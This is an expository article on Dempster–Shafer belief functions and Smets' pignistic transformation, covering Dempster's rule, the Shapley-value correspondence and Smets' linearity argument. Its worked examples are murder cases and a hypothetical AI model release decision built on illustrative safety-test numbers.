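# The pignistic transformation: turning belief functions into single probabilities for decisions

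## Belief functions and the release example used throughout

The pignistic transformation turns a belief function into an ordinary probability distribution. A belief function records partial evidence and represents ignorance as a gap between a lower and an upper probability. Philippe Smets proposed keeping beliefs in that form and applying the transformation only when someone has to make a decision. The name comes from the Latin *pignus*, a bet.

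Belief functions belong to evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory. The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics in the late 1960s, in articles on upper and lower probabilities, and Glenn Shafer made it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) describes the idea as a way for a person to distribute belief among rival hypotheses, giving some portions to single hypotheses and others only to groups of them. Engineers and analysts have applied the theory to robot perception, target tracking, medicine and auditing, among other fields.

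### Frames and masses

An analysis starts from a list of possible outcomes, exactly one of which is true. This list is called the *frame* and is usually written Ω. Choosing the frame requires judgement. Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, points out that a frame of possible diseases can contain only the diseases that doctors know at the time, and that many industrial disasters happen because nobody foresaw the scenario.

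A *mass function* m divides one unit of belief among the subsets of the frame. Mass on a set supports that set without favouring any of its members. A probability distribution differs only in that it must divide the whole unit among single outcomes.

Denœux's example is a murder with three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness reports having seen a man, but this witness is drunk 20% of the time. If the witness was sober, the murderer is Peter or John, so the set {Peter, John} gets a mass of 0.8. If the witness was drunk, the testimony carries no information, so the other 0.2 goes to the whole frame {Peter, John, Mary}. This 0.2 is the chance that the testimony is uninformative, so it is not evidence for Mary. Denœux notes that in a Bayesian analysis chance determines which answer is true, whereas here it determines what the evidence means.

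*Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2000) gives the example of a witness with a reliability of 0.7 who testifies that a killer is male. A Bayesian who starts with even odds on the killer's sex reaches a probability of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Smets instead gives "male" a belief of 0.7 and puts the other 0.3 on the whole frame. He argues that the extra 0.15 would be relevant only if some random process had picked the killer from a population that was half male. This is persuasive when the even odds stand for having no idea, but weaker when they rest on real knowledge of the population, which a Bayesian would be right to use.

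### Belief and plausibility

Two numbers summarise what a mass function implies for a set of outcomes A:

Bel(A) = the total mass on non-empty sets contained in A

Pl(A) = the total mass on sets that overlap A

*Belief*, Bel(A), measures the evidence that implies A. *Plausibility*, Pl(A), measures the evidence that does not contradict A. If no mass is assigned to the empty set, Pl(A) equals 1 minus the belief in the complement of A. In the murder case, {Peter, John} has belief 0.8 and plausibility 1. Mary has belief 0 and plausibility 0.2. John alone has belief 0 and plausibility 1, because the testimony does not single him out and no evidence rules him out.

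The gap between the two numbers is the *imprecision*. Dempster (2007), in *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*, presents the same information as three probabilities for every assertion, "for", "against" and "don't know", which add up to 1. For Mary they are 0, 0.8 and 0.2.

### A fair coin and an unknown coin

Suppose a coin is known to be fair. Then m({heads}) = 0.5 and m({tails}) = 0.5, and the belief and plausibility of heads are both 0.5. Whenever all the mass is on single outcomes, the belief function is an ordinary probability distribution.

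If nobody knows anything about a strangely bent coin, all the mass goes to the whole frame: m({heads, tails}) = 1. Heads and tails each have belief 0 and plausibility 1. Mass on the whole frame is called the *ignorance mass*.

Someone who must state a single probability will probably say 0.5 for both coins, which hides the difference between them. Zero does not express ignorance either, because if the number measures the strength of belief in heads, zero for heads amounts to complete confidence in tails. *Statistical evidence and belief functions* (1978) uses the bent coin to make this point, an old one that Shafer had taken up. The difference between the coins matters to anyone who can wait and gather evidence, since a hundred more flips would reveal a great deal about the bent coin and almost nothing about the fair one.

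Smets argues that no probability distribution can express total ignorance. Three pieces of paper, labelled A, B and C, each have a proposition written on them. You know that exactly one proposition is true, but not what any of them is. By symmetry, you should believe each to the same degree, α. You also have no more reason to believe C than "A or B", so "A or B" should get α as well. But probabilities add, so α + α = α. This makes α equal to 0, and the three probabilities then sum to 0 instead of 1. A belief function with all its mass on the whole frame satisfies all these conditions with α = 0.

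A Bayesian will reject the key step, from C to "A or B", because two papers out of three look like a better bet than one. The step is reasonable if belief means support from evidence, since there is no evidence for either. It is much less reasonable if belief means willingness to bet, and Smets accepted ordinary probabilities for betting.

### The credal set

The *credal set* of a belief function contains every probability distribution that gives each set of outcomes a probability between its belief and its plausibility. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (Cuzzolin, 2026) credits the term to the philosopher Isaac Levi. Splitting each mass in any proportions among the outcomes in its set, then adding up what each outcome receives, produces a distribution in the credal set, and every member can be produced this way. Bel(A) is the smallest probability that any of these distributions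 gives to A, and Pl(A) is the largest.

According to Dempster, the theory does not imply that a true probability lies between the bounds, since true probabilities appear nowhere in it. Denœux likewise calls the definition of the credal set purely formal. Shafer holds that reading beliefs as bounds on a set of possible probabilities leads to a different theory, that of imprecise probabilities, which Peter Walley developed furthest. The two theories revise beliefs by different rules when new information arrives. Philosophers dissatisfied with single probabilities have mostly turned to sets of probabilities, though Smith (2022) offers a model of degrees of belief that uses belief functions instead. Cuzzolin reports that some authors treat the theory of belief functions as a special case of robust statistics, where sets of distributions are the basic object.

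The disagreement affects how to describe a result, but not the arithmetic. A plausibility of 0.1 for some disaster means that a tenth of the evidential weight does not rule it out. This is a weaker claim than saying the disaster might happen one time in ten.

### Combining evidence: Dempster's rule

Real cases involve several pieces of evidence, and the theory merges them with Dempster's rule. Take one set from each mass function, intersect the sets, and multiply their masses. Do this for every pair, and add up the products that land on the same set. Some pairs may have nothing in common; their products land on the empty set and form the *conflict mass*, κ. Dempster's rule drops this mass and divides everything else by 1 − κ, so that the total is 1 again:

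m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = A] ÷ (1 − κ)

The intersection can produce a conclusion that neither source supports alone. In the murder case, suppose investigators also find a blond hair. John and Mary are blond, and Peter is not. The hair is a useful clue only if someone cleaned the room before the crime, which has a probability of 0.6, so {John, Mary} gets a mass of 0.6 and the whole frame gets 0.4. If the witness was sober and the room was clean, the murderer must be John, so John alone has a mass of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

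In the release example, an AI developer has to decide whether to release a new model. The frame has two outcomes, "catastrophe" if release leads to one and "safe" if it does not. The developer has three pieces of evidence. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

- A strong safety test supports "safe" with mass 0.8 and leaves 0.2 on the whole frame.
- A weaker safety test supports "safe" with mass 0.5 and leaves 0.5 on the whole frame.
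- An incident report supports "catastrophe" with mass 0.01 and leaves 0.99 on the whole frame.

The masses have the same meaning as the probability that the witness is sober. There is a 0.8 chance that the strong test works as intended, in which case a pass shows that release is safe, and a 0.2 chance that a pass gives no information about whether it is. This is a generous assumption, since few safety tests could show that release is safe even if they worked perfectly.

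The two tests agree, so there is no conflict. Together they fail to support "safe" only if both are worthless, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The combined mass is therefore 0.9 on "safe" and 0.1 on the whole frame. The formula for the combined support, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), is much older than the theory. Shafer traces it to George Hooper, an English bishop who used it in the seventeenth century to weigh the testimony of two witnesses to the same event.

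Adding the incident report gives four products:

| | Incident report: catastrophe (0.01) | Incident report: whole frame (0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests: safe (0.9)** | empty set, 0.009 | safe, 0.891 |
| **Tests: whole frame (0.1)** | catastrophe, 0.001 | whole frame, 0.099 |

The conflict mass is 0.009, the chance that the tests and the report are both sound, which cannot happen because they contradict each other. Dropping it and dividing the rest by 0.991 gives, to three decimals:

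| | Mass | Bel | Pl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| Safe | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.999 |
| Undecided (whole frame) | 0.100 | 1 | 1 |

Two assumptions matter a lot here. One is that the pieces of evidence are independent. Shafer's book required "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", and Smets concedes that "distinct" is ill-defined. The rule treats repeated evidence as new, so if the developer entered the strong test twice by mistake, the support for "safe" would rise from 0.8 to 0.96. If the weaker test shared every blind spot of the strong one, it would add nothing and the developer should leave it out, which would raise the plausibility of catastrophe from 0.101 to about 0.202. This is a serious worry for safety tests that come from the same team or rely on the same method.

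The other assumption is that the conflict can safely be discarded. In the release example it is under 1% of the total, so rescaling barely changes the numbers. Rescaling can distort the result when the conflict is large, as in a well-known example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor gives a brain tumour 0.99 and meningitis 0.01, while another gives concussion 0.99 and meningitis 0.01. Dempster's rule then makes meningitis certain, though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Denœux suggests that under heavy conflict an analyst may prefer a more cautious rule, which takes unions of sets instead of intersections and assumes only that at least one source is reliable. Smets left the conflict mass on the empty set, unscaled, as a record of how far the sources disagree. Dempster also finds it often sensible to work with unscaled masses and rescale only when interpreting the result.

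### The risk limit

To decide, the developer needs to know how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of release. Let release gain 1 unit if the model is safe and lose 99 units if it is not, and let holding the model back give 0. These units are utilities, numbers that express how desirable each consequence is. The standard rule for decisions with known probabilities, which Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, takes as the starting point for most methods in this field, is to weight each utility by its probability, add them up, and choose the act with the highest total. If p is the probability of catastrophe, release has an expected utility of

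(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−99) = 1 − 100p

which is above 0, the value of holding, only when p is below 0.01. That is the risk limit. More generally, if release gains G when it goes well and loses L when it goes badly, the limit is G ÷ (G + L), so a worse catastrophe means a lower limit.

A single probability of catastrophe would settle whether to release. But the evidence gives catastrophe a belief of 0.001 and a plausibility of 0.101, and the limit of 0.01 lies between them. Release has an expected utility of 0.9 at the lower bound and −9.1 at the upper bound. For any loss between roughly 9 and 1,000 times the gain, the limit falls inside the interval, so some distributions in the credal set favour release while others favour holding.

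The decision depends on how the undecided mass of 0.100 is split. If less than 9% of it belongs to "catastrophe", the total stays below 0.01 and release is the better choice. If more than 9% does, the developer should hold. Neither the tests nor the incident report shows how to split it, so the developer needs a further rule, either one that produces a single probability, as Smets' transformation does, or one for choosing directly from the interval.

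## Smets' two levels and how the pignistic transformation is computed

Smets' answer to the developer's problem is to leave the masses as they are and compute a single probability only when someone has to choose. He called his version of evidence theory the *transferable belief model*, and *The Transferable Belief Model* (Smets and Kennes, 1994) is its main statement. The model has two levels. At the *credal level* (from the Latin *credo*, I believe), a person holds beliefs as a mass function and revises them as evidence comes in. At the *pignistic level*, the person turns the masses into a probability distribution to find the act with the highest expected utility.

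The two levels are a reply to a standard argument for using probabilities throughout. Bayesians show that anyone who acts coherently, for example by never accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money, must act as if guided by a probability function. They conclude that the person's beliefs are probabilities. Smets accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion. He treats the probability function as a tool for finding the best act, and he thinks people can hold beliefs they never act on. He also concedes that nobody can observe a belief until it affects a decision, so he considers a theory of belief useless if it doesn't explain how beliefs lead to choices.

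With two levels, someone can bet at 0.5 on both the fair coin and the bent one while still assigning the two coins different belief masses.

The word "transferable" refers to how mass moves when new information rules out an outcome. In Smets' murder example, a witness with a reliability of 0.7 testifies that the killer is male. If the only male suspects are Phil and Tom, the testimony puts a mass of 0.7 on the set {Phil, Tom}. When investigators learn that Phil is innocent, the whole 0.7 moves to Tom, the only male suspect left.

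### Why Smets denied that belief is a bound on a hidden probability

The testimony gives "male" a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 1. For Smets, these numbers are not bounds on a definite but unknown probability that the killer is male. Many authors read belief functions that way from the early 1980s, and he complained that the literature was "poisoned by a serious confusion" as a result.

Smets objects that the story contains no such probability. The only chance in it is the 0.7 chance that the witness is reliable. He rejected the Bayesian figure of 0.85 because nobody drew the killer at random, and for the same reason there is no unknown frequency for 0.7 to be a lower bound on. He compares this with the rule that a court may not convict a suspect merely because the suspect belongs to a group whose members commit most crimes.

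The two readings agree on the interval from 0.7 to 1, but they differ when new information arrives. Adding one female suspect, Anna, makes the frame {Phil, Tom, Anna}, with a mass of 0.7 on {Phil, Tom} and 0.3 on the whole frame. The new information is that Phil has an alibi.

- In Smets' model, the 0.7 moves to Tom and the 0.3 moves to {Tom, Anna}. Tom has a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 1.
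- Someone who believes in a hidden probability has to keep every distribution in the credal set and update each one. One of them gives Phil 0.7, Anna 0.3 and Tom 0, and without Phil it makes Anna certainly guilty. Another gives Tom 1. Tom's probability could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and the testimony no longer counts against him at all.

The second result is so wide because it allows that the witness could only have been right about Phil, in which case the alibi discredits the witness. Smets' transfer assumes that the alibi has no bearing on the witness's reliability. This is fair if someone judged the witness's eyesight and honesty without regard to who the suspects were. It is harder to defend if Phil was the prime suspect, because clearing him then gives investigators a reason to doubt the testimony.

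### The formula

To convert a mass function into a probability, share each mass equally among the outcomes in its set, then add up what each outcome receives:

BetP(ω) = sum, over all sets A that contain ω, of m(A) ÷ [ |A| × (1 − m(∅)) ]

Here ω is a single outcome. The sum covers only the sets that contain ω, because mass on any other set does not support it. |A| is the number of outcomes in A, so m(A) ÷ |A| is each outcome's equal share of the mass on A. The conflict mass is m(∅), and dividing by 1 − m(∅) scales the shares up so that they total 1. If the analyst has already rescaled the masses with Dempster's rule, m(∅) is 0 and the divisor is 1.

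For Smets' witness and a frame of "male" and "female", the formula gives "male" 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.85. This is also the Bayesian figure, so Smets and the Bayesian would accept the same bets on the killer's sex. But Smets objects to storing 0.85 as the belief, because that number alone does not show that 0.15 of it came from splitting 0.3 equally between the two sexes. The figure also depends on how finely the frame divides the outcomes. If the frame lists Phil, Tom and Anna separately, the same testimony gives "male" 0.90.

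### A case with three outcomes

The murder case with Peter, John and Mary has more varied masses. Combining the testimony (0.8 on {Peter, John}) with the blond hair (0.6 on {John, Mary}) gives four:

- 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 on {John}, if both pieces of evidence are good
- 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 on {Peter, John}, if only the testimony is good
- 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 on {John, Mary}, if only the hair is good
- 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 on the whole frame, if neither is

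The sharing then goes as follows, with the belief and plausibility of each suspect for comparison:

| | Peter | John | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 0.48 on {John} | 0 | 0.480 | 0 |
| Share of 0.32 on {Peter, John} | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Share of 0.12 on {John, Mary} | 0 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Share of 0.08 on the whole frame | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| **BetP** | **0.187** | **0.727** | **0.087** |
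| Bel | 0 | 0.480 | 0 |
| Pl | 0.400 | 1 | 0.200 |

The probability of a set of outcomes is the sum of the probabilities of its members. For example, the probability that the murderer is blond, meaning John or Mary, is 0.813.

### The release example

The masses are 0.001 on "catastrophe", 0.899 on "safe" and 0.100 on both together. The equal split gives

BetP(catastrophe) = 0.001 + 0.100 ÷ 2 = 0.051

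BetP(safe) = 0.899 + 0.100 ÷ 2 = 0.949

The probability of catastrophe is 0.051, about five times the risk limit of 0.01. Releasing the model has an expected utility of 1 − 100 × 0.051 = −4.1, compared with 0 for holding it back, so the developer should hold it back.

Of the 0.051 probability of catastrophe, the incident report contributes 0.001 and the split of the ignorance mass contributes 0.050. The formula assigns "catastrophe" 50% of that mass, far above the 9% share at which holding becomes the better choice. More testing would help, but one more strong test would not be quite enough. If the developer passes a third independent test that supports "safe" with mass 0.8, as the strongest existing test does, the ignorance mass falls to about 0.020 and the probability of catastrophe to 0.0102, which is still just over the limit.

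The result is the same without rescaling the masses to remove the conflict. Before rescaling, the masses were 0.001 on "catastrophe", 0.099 on the whole frame and 0.009 on the empty set, and the formula again gives (0.001 + 0.0495) ÷ 0.991 = 0.051. This probability doesn't show how large the conflict was.

### New evidence goes in before the conversion

A person who has computed a pignistic probability and then learns something new could update either the probability or the masses. Smets (2013), in *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty*, first published in 1990, argues for returning to the credal level, updating the masses and converting again. Updating before converting can give a different result from converting before updating, and he gives this as the reason for having two levels.

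Phil's alibi shows the difference. Before the alibi, the pignistic probabilities are 0.45 for Phil, 0.45 for Tom and 0.10 for Anna. Ruling out Phil and rescaling the rest gives Tom 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.82. If the investigators update the masses first, Tom alone has a mass of 0.7 and Tom and Anna together have 0.3, so the conversion gives Tom 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. The first figure is lower because converting early gives Phil half of the testimony's 0.7, and rescaling after the alibi then moves part of that half to Anna, whom the testimony does not implicate.

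Bayesians reply that someone who bets at 0.82 on Tom, conditional on Phil's innocence, and then at 0.85 once Phil is cleared has changed odds without learning anything beyond the condition itself. That looks like an inconsistency a bookmaker could exploit. Smets was aware of the problem. His annotated list of his work, *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, includes a 1993 paper arguing that nobody can construct a sure loss against the model even though it does not update by Bayes' rule.

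Some machine learning systems keep both levels. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) trains image classifiers that output belief values for sets of classes, so a network can put weight on "cat or dog" without choosing between them. The pignistic probability determines the predicted class, while lower and upper bounds on that class's probability still measure the network's uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. A version for language models computes a belief function, then masses, then a probability distribution for each token, the unit of text these models produce.

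### Bounds, ordinary probabilities and insufficient reason

For any set of outcomes A, BetP(A) lies between Bel(A) and Pl(A). All three include the full mass of every set that lies entirely inside A, and none includes the mass of sets that don't overlap A. When a set only partly overlaps A, Bel(A) excludes its mass, BetP(A) includes a fraction of it, and Pl(A) includes all of it.

The formula also leaves an ordinary probability distribution unchanged, because all the mass is on single outcomes and there is none to share. If a coin is known to land heads 70% of the time, the pignistic probability of heads is 0.7.

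At the other extreme, if all the mass is on the whole frame, each of n outcomes gets 1/n. This is the old principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities when nothing favours one outcome over another. Smets calls his rule a generalised version because it applies the principle separately within each set that has mass. He credits the rule to two works from 1982: a book chapter by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, *On several representations of an uncertain body of evidence*, and a comment by P. M. Williams on a paper by Shafer in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*. According to Smets, they proposed it on intuition, and he derived it from requirements on bets. Smets (2005) went further and argued that anyone who accepts expected utility theory must use the rule.

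The principle is easiest to accept when the person has no reason to favour any member of the set. The developer may well have such a reason, for instance if earlier models of the same kind caused no catastrophes. In Smets' model, that evidence belongs at the credal level, where it moves mass from the whole frame to "safe". If the developer leaves it out, the equal split gives half of the undecided mass to a catastrophe.

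### The Shapley value

The same formula appears in cooperative game theory, which studies how people who earn something together might divide it. Lloyd Shapley proposed this division, now called the Shapley value, in 1953. Miranda and Montes (2018) set out the correspondence in *Shapley and Banzhaf values as probability transformations*. Outcomes correspond to players, and Bel(A) is the payoff that the coalition A can guarantee for itself, out of a total of 1. The credal set corresponds to the *core*, the set of divisions that give every coalition at least what it could guarantee alone, and BetP is the Shapley value.

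Shapley's procedure looks quite different from sharing masses. The players arrive one at a time, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the guaranteed payoff. The Shapley value is a player's average over all possible orders of arrival. For player i in a game with n players:

value(i) = sum, over all coalitions A without i, of [ |A|! × (n − |A| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ Bel(A with i) − Bel(A) ]

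The factor in the first brackets is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of A arrive before i. In the murder case, the relevant beliefs are 0.48 for {John}, 0.80 for {Peter, John}, 0.60 for {John, Mary}, 1 for all three suspects, and 0 for the rest. There are six orders:

| Order of arrival | Peter | John | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter, John, Mary | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Peter, Mary, John | 0 | 1 | 0 |
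| John, Peter, Mary | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| John, Mary, Peter | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Mary, Peter, John | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mary, John, Peter | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.187** | **0.727** | **0.087** |

The averages match BetP. For example, the 0.12 on {John, Mary} becomes available only when the second of the two arrives. Each arrives second in half of the orders, so each receives 0.06 on average. *Weighted Average-convexity and Cooperative Games* (2022) also gives the Shapley value in this form, with the members of each coalition sharing its coefficient equally.

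Shapley showed that his division is the only one that meets four conditions: it distributes the whole total, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and is linear, meaning that the value of a weighted mixture of games is the same mixture of their values. These conditions are attractive as a standard of fairness between partners, but they are less obviously reasons for choosing a probability, since an outcome such as "catastrophe" has no claim to a fair share of the undecided mass. The connection shows that the formula is mathematically natural, but betting with the probabilities it gives needs a separate justification.

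### In what sense BetP is the centre of the credal set

Writers on the subject often call BetP the centre of gravity of the credal set. Each row of the table above is one of the set's corners, or extreme points. More precisely, according to Miranda and Montes, BetP is the average of these corners, with each corner weighted by the number of orders that produce it. In the murder case, six orders produce only five corners, because two orders make John certainly guilty, so that corner counts twice.

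Other definitions of the centre give other numbers:

| | Peter | John | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetP, corners weighted by orders | 0.187 | 0.727 | 0.087 |
| Plain average of the five corners | 0.224 | 0.672 | 0.104 |
| Average over the whole set, all points weighted equally | 0.193 | 0.710 | 0.097 |

Game theorists call the plain average of the corners the core-centroid and the average over the whole set the core-center (*A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games*, 2025). In *Coalitional game theory VS Imprecise probabilities*, Montes adds two more centres based on distances from the edges and notes that BetP equals the plain average of the corners when every order produces a different corner.

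Smets himself uses the average over the whole set when a real chance exists and all anyone knows is that it lies in that set. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013), which he wrote in 1994, derives the betting probability for this case by averaging over the set with every point weighted equally. If John's guilt had a true probability and investigators knew only that it belonged to a distribution in the credal set, Smets would bet at 0.710. He bets at 0.727 because he thinks that the masses describe evidence and that no such probability exists.

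BetP is guaranteed to lie inside the credal set because belief functions have a property that game theorists call convexity, which means that adding an outcome to a set raises its belief at least as much as adding that outcome to any of the set's subsets. Smets offered his formula for any measure of belief that never falls when a set grows, which includes many functions that are not convex. *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (2009) notes that some of these functions have consistent bounds but a Shapley value outside the core. Applying the formula beyond belief functions can therefore produce a probability that violates the original bounds.

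These distinctions don't affect the release example. With two outcomes, the credal set is a line segment that runs from a catastrophe probability of 0.001 to one of 0.101. The segment has two corners, there are two orders of arrival, and all three averages equal the midpoint, 0.051.

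## Why Smets held that only this formula will do

Smets did not think people were free to choose among these centres. In his annotated list of publications, he describes his 2005 paper on the subject as proving that the pignistic transformation is "compulsory". His argument relies mainly on the premises that a rational person maximises expected utility under a single probability distribution, and that the rule for turning beliefs into that distribution must be linear, which he explains with a story about buying a drink for a friend. Two further conditions, which he thought "hardly arguable", complete the proof.

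### Sure loss and the single probability

The argument for using a single probability is that it avoids a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this argument in the 1920s and 1930s. According to Denœux, Smets used probabilities for decisions in order to avoid Dutch books.

Suppose that in the release example one ticket pays 1 unit if release leads to a catastrophe and another pays 1 unit if release is safe, so exactly one of them will pay. The developer has to name a price for each ticket, and a trader may then buy or sell at that price. If the developer uses the beliefs, 0.001 and 0.899, as prices, the trader buys both tickets for 0.900 and collects 1, so the developer loses 0.100 for certain. If the developer uses the plausibilities, 0.101 and 0.999, the trader sells the developer both tickets for 1.100, and they pay back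 only 1. The developer avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to 1. By the same reasoning, when there are more outcomes, the price of a ticket on a set must equal the total price of the tickets on its members, so the prices form a probability distribution.

Smets took this result from the Bayesians without proving it again. He added his own assumption that the probability depends only on the person's beliefs and the list of outcomes, which he presents as a translation of the saying that beliefs guide our actions. The assumption means that neither the stakes nor the person's dislike of thin evidence can affect the conversion. The stakes come in afterwards, through the utilities.

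### The friend who comes for a drink

Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two friends, G and J, visits you this evening. You want to serve the drink your guest prefers, but you can buy only one of beer, wine and coke. Smets points out two ways to work out the probability that your guest prefers each drink. You can convert your beliefs about each friend's preference into probabilities and average the results, because each friend is equally likely to come. Or you can first work out your beliefs about the guest's preference and then convert those into probabilities.

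Smets gives no numbers, so suppose that your beliefs about G put a mass of 0.4 on {beer} and 0.6 on {beer, wine}. For J, you have 0.4 on {coke} and 0.6 on all three drinks. Converting first gives:

| | Beer | Wine | Coke |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetP if G comes | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| BetP if J comes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **Average** | **0.45** | **0.25** | **0.30** |

The other way is to combine the masses first. G comes with probability 0.5, and the mass on G wanting beer or wine is 0.6, so the visitor's mass on {beer, wine} is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. In the same way, {beer} gets 0.2, {coke} gets 0.2 and the set of all three drinks gets 0.3. Splitting each mass equally among the drinks in its set gives beer 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.45, wine 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25 and coke 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.30, the same as before.

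Smets thinks it reasonable to require this agreement of any conversion rule T, for any two mass functions and any chance α:

T(α m₁ + (1 − α) m₂) = α T(m₁) + (1 − α) T(m₂)

This is the linearity axiom, and many plausible rules fail it. One such rule takes the plausibility of each drink and rescales the three numbers to total 1. Under this rule, beer gets 0.449 if you convert before mixing and 0.421 if you mix before converting. You would then have two fair prices for the same bet on beer, depending only on the order of the calculation. Daniel (2005), in *On Probabilistic Transformations of Belief Functions*, finds the same failure for the rule that rescales beliefs instead of plausibilities.

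### The proof

One remaining condition, *anonymity*, means that relabelling the outcomes relabels the probabilities and changes nothing else. The other, the *impossible-event axiom*, gives an impossible event a probability of zero.

Take any mass function with no mass on the empty set. It is a mixture of very simple ones, each with all its mass on a single set A, and the weights of the mixture are the masses m(A). By linearity,

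T(m) = sum, over all sets A, of m(A) × T(all mass on A)

It is therefore enough to know what T does when all the mass is on one set A. Outcomes outside A are impossible and get zero. Swapping two members of A leaves the mass function unchanged, so by anonymity they must have equal probabilities. The probabilities total 1, so each member gets 1 ÷ |A|. Putting this back into the sum gives each outcome the total of m(A) ÷ |A| over all the sets A that contain it, which is the pignistic formula.

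The proof needs the restriction on the empty set because the full formula also divides by 1 − m(∅), which isn't a linear operation. Suppose one mass function has 0.5 on the empty set and 0.5 on {beer}, and another has all its mass on {wine}. Converting each to probabilities and then averaging gives beer 0.5. Averaging the masses first and then converting gives beer 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.33. The argument therefore supports equal sharing among outcomes, but it does not settle when to rescale for conflict.

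### From the 1989 axioms to the 2005 paper

Smets first derived the formula in 1989, in a paper published in 1990. He assumed only that a measure of belief never falls when a set grows and gives equivalent propositions the same value, without assuming that it is a belief function. He then had to work out what happens to such beliefs when a random device, with a known chance α of one result, picks between two situations.

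Smets required that the combined belief in a set depend only on the two original beliefs in that set, vary continuously with them, rise when either rises, and equal them when they are the same. He then took four situations and combined them in two orders, pairing the first with the second and then, alternatively, with the third. The device selects each situation with the same overall chance in both cases, so the final beliefs must match. This requirement gives a known equation whose only solutions are weighted averages, possibly on a stretched scale of belief.

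A further axiom removes the stretching by requiring betting probabilities to obey the ordinary law that the probability of beer is α times its probability if G comes plus (1 − α) times its probability if J comes. Beliefs and betting probabilities then average in the same way, so the conversion must be linear. Anonymity and a few basic properties of probability fix the rest. One of these properties is that a belief that is already a probability stays unchanged. The shorter proof doesn't need to assume this, because a probability distribution is a mixture of masses on single outcomes.

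The 1989 derivation covers more kinds of belief, but it takes the averaging of betting probabilities as an axiom. Smets (2005) tried to justify this axiom, arguing that anyone who accepts expected utility theory must also accept this averaging, called linearity. Under expected utility theory, an act's value before the coin lands is the average of its value if G comes and its value if J comes. If that holds for every act, including a bet on each single drink, the betting probabilities must average too.

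According to Daniel, Smets first relied on the principle of insufficient reason and replaced it with linearity in later papers. But the 1989 derivation already had linearity as a theorem, and Smets presented the principle as a consequence of his axioms. Both versions use anonymity, so the later papers changed the emphasis more than the content.

### Buying and selling at different prices

The sure-loss argument assumes that the developer must buy and sell each ticket at the same price. Theories of imprecise probability drop this assumption. Smets traces the idea of stating degrees of belief as intervals to C. A. B. Smith in 1961, I. J. Good in 1962 and Peter Walley in 1991. Smets also cites Smith's paper for the Latin word behind "pignistic".

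With two prices, the developer buys a ticket for no more than its belief and sells it for no less than its plausibility. A trader who buys both tickets pays at least 0.101 + 0.999 = 1.100 for a guaranteed payoff of 1. A trader who sells both receives at most 0.001 + 0.899 = 0.900 and owes 1, so the trader loses at least 0.100 in either case.

A person can avoid sure loss without having a single probability. Denœux explains that the lower expected value of a bet is its smallest expected value under any distribution in the credal set. If the developer accepts only bets whose lower expected value is at least zero, then each accepted bet, and therefore their total, has an expected value of at least zero under every distribution in the set. A total that was certain to be negative would have a negative expected value under all of them, so no set of these bets can guarantee a loss.

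Smets has a better case when the person cannot decline to trade. Suppose you must choose between 0.40 in cash and a ticket that pays 1 if the bent coin lands heads, and separately between 0.40 in cash and a ticket that pays 1 if the same toss lands tails. If you judge each choice by its worst case, you take the cash twice and get 0.80, although both tickets together would have paid 1 for certain. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.5 takes both tickets, because each is worth 0.50 to them.

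The usual defence is that you should consider the two offers together. The pair of tickets pays 1 in the worst case, so even a very cautious person would take it. This works when you know about both offers at once, but it helps less when an organisation makes many related choices in separate departments. Offers that arrive one after another, with news in between, raise further problems for both sides.

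Smets' first premise is therefore stronger than coherence requires. A single probability protects a person who prices each bet separately, and it always produces a decision. The developer, who must either release the model or hold it back, would need another rule to decide from two prices.

### Linear rules that never form a probability

The drink story singles out one rule only if the first premise is already in place. Suppose that the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and that you value each drink by its worst case within every set that has mass. Beer is then worth 0.4 if G comes, because your beliefs about G put a mass of 0.4 on {beer}, and 0 if J comes, so its average value is 0.2. Your combined beliefs about the visitor put 0.2 on {beer}, so beer is again worth 0.2. Mixing before or after valuing the drinks gives the same result, and neither order requires a probability for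 what the visitor wants.

Denœux shows that the same holds for valuing acts by their best case and for any fixed compromise between best and worst. All these rules value each set and add up the values, weighted by the masses. The pignistic rule does this too, valuing each set at the average utility of its members. Jean-Yves Jaffray had already found axioms for this whole family of rules, and Smets arrives at one member of it only because he insists on a single probability.

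One can also ask why the conversion should agree with a coin toss when it does not agree with other operations. In the case of Phil's alibi, Smets accepted that updating before converting gave Tom 0.85 and updating afterwards gave 0.82. He can reasonably answer that before the coin lands you have learned nothing, so you are in one state of belief and should have one price for beer. An alibi is new evidence that changes your state of belief, and in his model you update on it before converting.

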